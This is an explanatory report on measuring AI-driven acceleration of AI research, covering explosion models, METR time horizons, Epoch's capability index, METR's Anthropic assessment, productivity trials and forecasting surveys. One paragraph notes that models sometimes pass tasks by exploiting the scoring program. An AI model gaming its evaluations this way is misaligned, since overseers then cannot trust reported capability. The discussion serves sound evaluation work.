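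Tadepalli's model distinguishes two kinds of progress, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI system produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people soon limit research. If only capability improves, the software needs as much computing to run as before, so with a fixed number of chips, automating more tasks spreads the same computing over more work. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress, and the slower one limits its speed.

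He then estimated a version of r for each, using published estimates of algorithmic progress for efficiency and METR's time horizon for capability. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

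Both estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only barely above. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of draws, and efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent. The share of draws that led to an explosion was zero among the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest.

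The 49 percent is probably too high for the real world, because Tadepalli's model includes only the computing that runs AI researchers and leaves out possible shortages of computing for experiments and training. Even if the estimate of 1.07 for r is right, the explosion could be slow. With that r, a β of 1 and a starting growth rate of 1, the simple model takes 14 years to reach infinity.

### Chips, experiments and data

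AI researchers need to test their ideas, and tests on large models use a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and most of the rest went into experiments. If the number of AI researchers rose a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each would have a hundredth as much computing for experiments. Better researchers would choose experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how far that could make up for the shortage. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative prices of research labour and experimental computing to estimate how well labour can replace computing, but their results were inconclusive.

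Better algorithms may also be useful only with larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect until the developer gets more compute. There is evidence for a milder version of this effect. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithmic progress was about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones.

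AI may be good at improving only some parts of a system. If training requires two processes that cost the same, making one of them a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by only about half. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Automation could therefore cause a spurt of progress that ends when the easy parts are finished. An observer who relied on the growth rate alone could not tell this spurt from the start of an explosion.

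The acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. An AI system can quickly try thousands of changes to code, using a program that checks whether each one makes it run faster, but nothing similar exists for running a hospital. AI systems might therefore improve rapidly at writing algorithms and solving mathematical problems but slowly at most other work. More good data might help there, but people would have to collect it.

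A shortage of chips is less of a problem if AI also helps to produce them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by whether the feedback loops include software alone, software and chip technology, or both of these plus chip production. The third kind is not limited by a fixed supply of chips, but it is likely to be slower because people or machines have to build the factories.

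Money can create a loop as well. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Davidson and colleagues show that such loops can combine to accelerate progress even when no single loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Funding for the combined loop can still run out if the cost of each new generation grows faster than the income it creates.

### The loop's present strength

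The figures for r apply to a future in which AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people do much of the work. They multiply three numbers:

1. The returns to research effort. They estimate that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of the growth rates is 1.
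2. How much a better model raises research effort. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.
3. How much better algorithms raise the ECI. Comparisons of models trained with different amounts of computing suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points when effective training compute grows 2.7-fold.

Progress sustains itself if the product of these numbers is above 1. Given the first and third numbers, one extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive for the product to reach 1.

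Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI was saving engineers any time, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product is then 0.56, so the loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to reach 1.

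Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only engineers' productivity, and research needs other inputs too. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If so, a fourfold gain in their productivity would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong.

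That is the lower end of Naam's estimate that the loop must become five to ten times stronger. In Cunningham's calculation, Naam's range corresponds to AI having raised research effort 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold so far. The two estimates may therefore differ mainly in how much AI already helps. But the speed of algorithmic progress matters just as much. The table gives the strength of the loop for several values of both, assuming that research effort triples each year. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported a gain of 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

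| Algorithmic progress per year | AI has raised research effort 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

All three rates of progress come from published estimates. The tenfold estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), counts improvements in every stage of development, not only pretraining. If it and the engineers' estimate are both right, the loop is already self-sustaining. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean lower returns and a weaker loop.

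The gain per point has probably not been constant. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain per point over those 8 would be 19 percent, which is above the threshold. An average over more than a year can therefore fall below the threshold even if the loop has recently become strong enough to exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

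### Why the estimates differ

According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speedup than the last, and that faster progress would require exponentially more computing and money. He also sees no acceleration yet. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas do find that AI progress has accelerated, but research spending has risen so much that each unit of progress costs more than before. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

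The increasing effort needed for progress is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. It suggests that β is above zero, which almost everyone in this debate accepts, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. With the Cambridge values, human researchers would need 65 percent more effort to keep the growth rate constant each time the software doubled. After full automation, each doubling would provide 100 percent more effort, so progress would accelerate.

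A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If its strength is 0.56, software eventually improves about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help, since 1 / (1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. Progress would still slow if the developer stopped adding people and chips. METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is therefore compatible with Naam's view that no explosion is under way.

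Most of the disagreement is about a few numbers that AI companies could measure. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all his other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold, partly because companies have revealed little since 2024 about how much computing they use to train their models. His calculation leaves out the need for experiments, which could be just as important.

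Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing for experiments, and compare the results. Because this would be expensive, they also propose that companies ask their research managers how much faster research would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a shortage of chips would soon limit the progress from a surge of automated researchers.

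## Measurements of AI progress and of AI's help in research

The economic models depend on how fast AI systems are improving and how much of that improvement comes from AI itself. Computer-scored tests measure the first fairly well, at least for the kinds of work they cover. The second is harder to measure because nobody can run the same company twice, once with AI and once without it.

### How METR builds a time horizon

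Most benchmarks make poor long-term records. Models soon score close to 100 percent, and researchers then move to a harder test whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. METR got around this by ranking tasks by how long they take people. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, it combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 small steps from software development that take between 1 and 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress if they have eight hours. METR then works out the horizon as follows:

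1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as the human time gets longer.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the 50% time horizon. The point where it crosses 80 percent is the 80% horizon.

The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through those two points, the usual choice for such fits, gives the model a 33 percent chance of success on a 16-hour task, but a 95 percent chance only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. A five-hour horizon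 at 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that people can rely on the model to do five hours of work unsupervised.

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later on METR's revised tasks. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days.

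| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

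The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. The last column below shows how long it would take to get from 16 hours to 160 hours, which is about a month of full-time work:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 14 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

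A later start date captures a recent change of pace but uses fewer models, so a single unusual one has more influence. Estimates published since then fall in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a doubling time of about four months. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* gives growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the computing they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and that they can't keep increasing it so quickly once it is a sizable part of all their computing.

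### Where the horizon stops being reliable

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row of the series is a lower bound. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the tasks used in the original calculations took people eight hours or less, and METR was building longer ones. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust.

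The shortage of long tasks was already a problem before that. The Decoder criticizes the use of only 14 samples, which must refer to the longer tasks, since there are 66 of the shortest kind alone. A model that completes 7 of 14 tasks has a measured success rate of 50 percent, but its true rate could easily be between 27 and 73 percent. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise.

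Cheating adds to the uncertainty because models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program, and evaluators have to decide how to count those attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three legitimately, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 60 percent if the evaluator counts the cheats as successes, 30 percent if they count as failures, and 43 percent if they are discarded. The model's horizon could therefore be longer or shorter than those tasks depending on the scoring rule, even though its capability is the same.

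Work that passes an automated test may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed its tests.

Horizons seem to be growing outside programming too. METR's *Featured Research* reports that nine benchmarks in fields including mathematics, robotics and self-driving cars showed rates of improvement broadly similar to METR's original doubling time of seven months. But these are still benchmarks, so they don't show how well models do on work that is hard to score.

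### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, combines scores from different benchmarks and doesn't use human working times. Each model gets one number, for its ability, and each benchmark gets two, for its difficulty and for how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. Epoch can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

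The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures.

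Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb for converting these points into time horizons, in which five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year the horizon doubles every 130 days, and at 16.4 points every 111 days. These rates agree well with METR's own trend, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the rule comes from METR's measurements and both organisations rely on tasks that are easy to score. Since each doubling corresponds to the same number of points, a straight line on the index is compatible with exponential growth in what models can do.

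### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the assessment on 5 November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews.

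The main result uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this result, the interviews and other data, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

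Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Someone who follows only released products will therefore see any acceleration late.

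METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI. If Anthropic now progresses at 2 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, and without AI the company would progress at 1.2 times its old pace. AI then multiplies the pace of progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total, the same calculation gives a multiplier of 1.2 to 2.1. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown since then.

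Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* listed the main alternatives to this guess earlier in the year, when only Mythos Preview looked unusually strong: chance, an unusually large one-off increase in training compute, and a company catching up after falling behind. Chance is now unlikely, since even the low end of the interval is 1.5. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason either. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but no faster than before.

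Catching up with other companies is harder to rule out as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Naam thinks it accounts for much of the acceleration, and METR gives reasons why the company's rate from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. A rough calculation also supports this explanation. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates 1.5 points on the AECI with about a month of progress, or 18 points a year. Dividing by the 1.9-fold speedup gives an earlier rate of about 9.5 points a year. If the AECI and Epoch's scale are comparable, which is uncertain, that earlier rate was well below the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the best models from all companies, and Anthropic's current rate is about 1.3 times that industry trend.

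METR lists two other reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and the AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further, more research tasks may soon be automated, and the AECI has sometimes risen less than models' effects in the real world. METR did not expect a shortage of ideas, data or computing power to stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

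The biggest weakness is that the public can't check the work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

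Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports disagreements within METR's team. According to Zvi, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that its members found what they were looking for. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and could have gained from appearing to progress quickly. However, METR said that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

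That risk report matters because Anthropic has set thresholds for how much AI may speed up the company's research before it has to take further precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

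OpenAI also reports an acceleration, with the perplexity of its models improving much faster in 2026, but it gives AI less of the credit. The company attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Its measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. It differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model could do far more. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also mentions Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

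### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated in November, estimates how often AI agents finish, without help, the tasks that the company's researchers actually give them. Between March and October the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

The type of work affects agents' success as much as its length does. In one breakdown, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The rate for analysis in general was 58 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

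Four of OpenAI's percentages are enough for a rough version of METR's method. The table below takes the middle of each band as the length of the task (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws a logistic curve through the two points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
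| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In these data, agents are improving quickly on tasks they sometimes complete, at almost the pace of METR's benchmark, but the length of task they complete dependably has hardly changed. The second result is much less certain, because the tasks in both bands take far longer than 16 minutes. If success on the longest tasks in March had been 11 percent instead of 13, the 80% horizon for March would be 22 minutes, and the horizon would seem to have shrunk by October.

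Naam based his November post on the 80% horizon. He raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and got a horizon of about 16 minutes. Similar data from Google gave him 9 minutes. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR horizons gives results 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, had implied horizons more than 100 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

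Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as five hours on METR's scale might count as half an hour at OpenAI. Even a full tenfold difference would only reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of 3.3. Real tasks are also less clearly defined than benchmark tasks, and they aren't set up so that a program can check the answer.

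Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job one can hand to an AI system at work, but it is weaker evidence that AI progress is slow. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. If they start handing over harder two-hour tasks, better agents may show the same success rate as before. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks has changed, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that this could also explain part of the measured improvement. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would avoid the problem.

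The data also cover only the work that agents do alone. Agents that fail a task two times out of three can still save a researcher time if their mistakes are easy to spot, and people at Anthropic told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people. OpenAI's researchers said that every central idea they could name for GPT-6 Astra came from people. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

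Public records of discoveries offer a check that doesn't depend on what companies disclose. In August 2026 METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records count finished results, so they are closer to what matters than benchmarks are. But they lag, because a discovery made inside a company appears only when the company publishes it.

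### Whether AI makes researchers faster

The most rigorous way to measure AI's help is a randomised trial. METR ran one in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Developers who could mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, gives these results:

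| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had slowed them to 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. The slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in late 2026, because the models are now far better. People may well still misjudge their own speed, however.

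METR started a larger trial and by November 2025 had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR could not finish the trial because developers had become so reliant on AI that they would not work without it, and that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result. Bowley wrote the post partly to correct claims that the new trial had found an 18 percent gain.

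This kind of refusal can bias a trial towards showing no effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. If the developer withholds the five that AI speeds up, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the trial will show no benefit. A fair comparison group becomes harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking one question about speed and three about the value of their work. The two can differ because people may use AI for minor tasks they would otherwise have skipped, in which case finishing twice as many tasks does not create twice the value. The median reported gain in value was 1.4-fold to 2-fold. If workers exaggerated by as much as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true gain would be between zero and about a third.

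Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users had put the figure for Claude Mythos 5 at about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026), its review of Anthropic's February risk report, had similarly criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

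A claim such as "four times as productive" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests defining it precisely to mean that the company would be equally happy with no AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026.

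OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. The answers are still opinions, but respondents have to weigh AI against something whose value they know.

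### More code, faster researchers and faster progress

Companies can count code and agent activity much more easily than they can measure research. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share alone does not measure speed. Total output is five times as large if people write as much code as before and Claude adds four times that amount, but it is unchanged if Claude only replaces code that people would have written.

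Activity figures measure progress even less directly. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day they worked themselves, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October, the median researcher's daily agent use cost $2,400 at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. These figures measure what goes into research, so they could double even if all the additional agent time were spent on bad ideas.

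Both companies have also tried to describe how much research AI does. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Anthropic said in the same month that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it used its own models to rate the work.

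Total code output is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, although others at METR disagree. The simplest version of the argument assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between coding and the rest of the job. A researcher's output is then multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the job, which is 2 if coding was a third of the work and 2.8 if it was half.

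If the elasticity is near zero, instant coding could at most double the output of researchers who used to spend half their time on it, so they would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore seems to rule out such a strict bottleneck. But this assumes each line is as useful as before. AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may now code experiments they would once have rejected as a waste of time.

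Researchers who work faster do not speed up progress by the same factor either. With their pay at a third of the cost of developing a model, as before, and an elasticity of one, the gain in the pace of research is the cube root of the gain in productivity:

| Estimate | Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
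| Kwa's minimum | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Anthropic engineers' estimate earlier in 2026 | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic's Slack polls in October | 12-fold | 2.3-fold |

METR's central judgement implied that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. On these assumptions, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers 4.6 times as productive, which is more than Redwood thought likely for Mythos but much less than staff now claim. At the low end of METR's range, where AI multiplies the pace by 1.2, they would have to be only about 1.8 times as productive. The required gains would be smaller if AI also helps researchers get more out of each experiment, and larger if much of the improvement in Anthropic's models comes from its growing supply of chips, which AI assistance does not directly increase.

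OpenAI's survey allows a similar calculation. If labour makes up a third of the inputs and computing two thirds, losing 40 percent of the staff would slow research by about 16 percent, and losing 30 percent of the computing would slow it by about 21 percent. If the agents are worth as much as either loss, they must be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3. Staff gave the two answers to separate questions, yet the results agree well, and they fall at the bottom of the range that METR's study implies for Anthropic.

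## Expert surveys, forecasters and asset prices

Forecasting a date from measurements of AI progress requires judging how the trends will continue. AI researchers and professional forecasters state their judgements openly. Investors mostly don't, but economists try to infer investors' beliefs from interest rates and share prices.

### Survey answers depend on the question

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. In 2023, 2,778 took part, about 15 percent of those invited. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047. AI Impacts asked others when machines would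 be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave the same odds by 2116.

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for all occupations (2116) should be no later than the date for all tasks (2047). AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The question about all occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made respondents think of harder cases.

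Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. People asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year implied later dates than people asked for the year when the chance would reach a given level. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), such effects suggest that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AI. The forecast date for machines that can do every task has also moved quickly, from 2060 in AI Impacts' 2022 survey to 2047 a year later and 2042 in the latest one.

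The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build a track record, defines AGI using lists of tests.

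| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI researchers, latest survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| FRI's experts, 2026 | AGI by FRI's definition, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
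| FRI's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and hard exams, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

FRI's dates are conditional forecasts. The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80 percent, so the date with an unconditional chance of 50 percent is later than 2050. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although they come from similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900. Because the two questions define AGI differently, a date quoted without its definition can mislead readers about how soon forecasters expect AGI.

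### How AI 2027 got its date

Some forecasters build explicit models instead of asking for opinions. The best-known models come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then advance to superintelligence within 2027.

The group's method for dating the scenario had four steps:

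1. Extend METR's 80% time horizon into the future.
2. Guess how long the horizon must be for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can replace a company's programmers and far outperform them.
3. Bring the date forward to allow for AI speeding up its own development.
4. For each later milestone, estimate how long human researchers would need to reach it alone, and shorten that time by the expected help from AI.

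With the middle estimate for every input, the forecast arrival date of the superhuman coder was January 2027 if the horizon grew faster than exponentially and September 2028, twenty months later, if it grew exponentially.

According to a note added to the scenario, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, but their medians were later. For example, if a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and 45 percent to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" future.

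### A revision that was mostly not about AI

In December 2025 the group replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. AI first automates coding. It then acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI can do all AI research, and the model estimates how fast it then improves itself. The group runs the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates. Some inputs come from data, but most are intuitive guesses.

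With middle estimates, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides up the delay:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New values for inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
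| Counting the computing needed for experiments | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years came from AI progress itself, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from fixing the model. The old version left out how software improvements get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its "doom timeline" and now expected superintelligence in 2034. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, this and similar articles contained substantial errors. The group's website by default showed results based on the estimates of one forecaster, Eli Lifland, and journalists had mistaken them for those of his colleague Kokotajlo.

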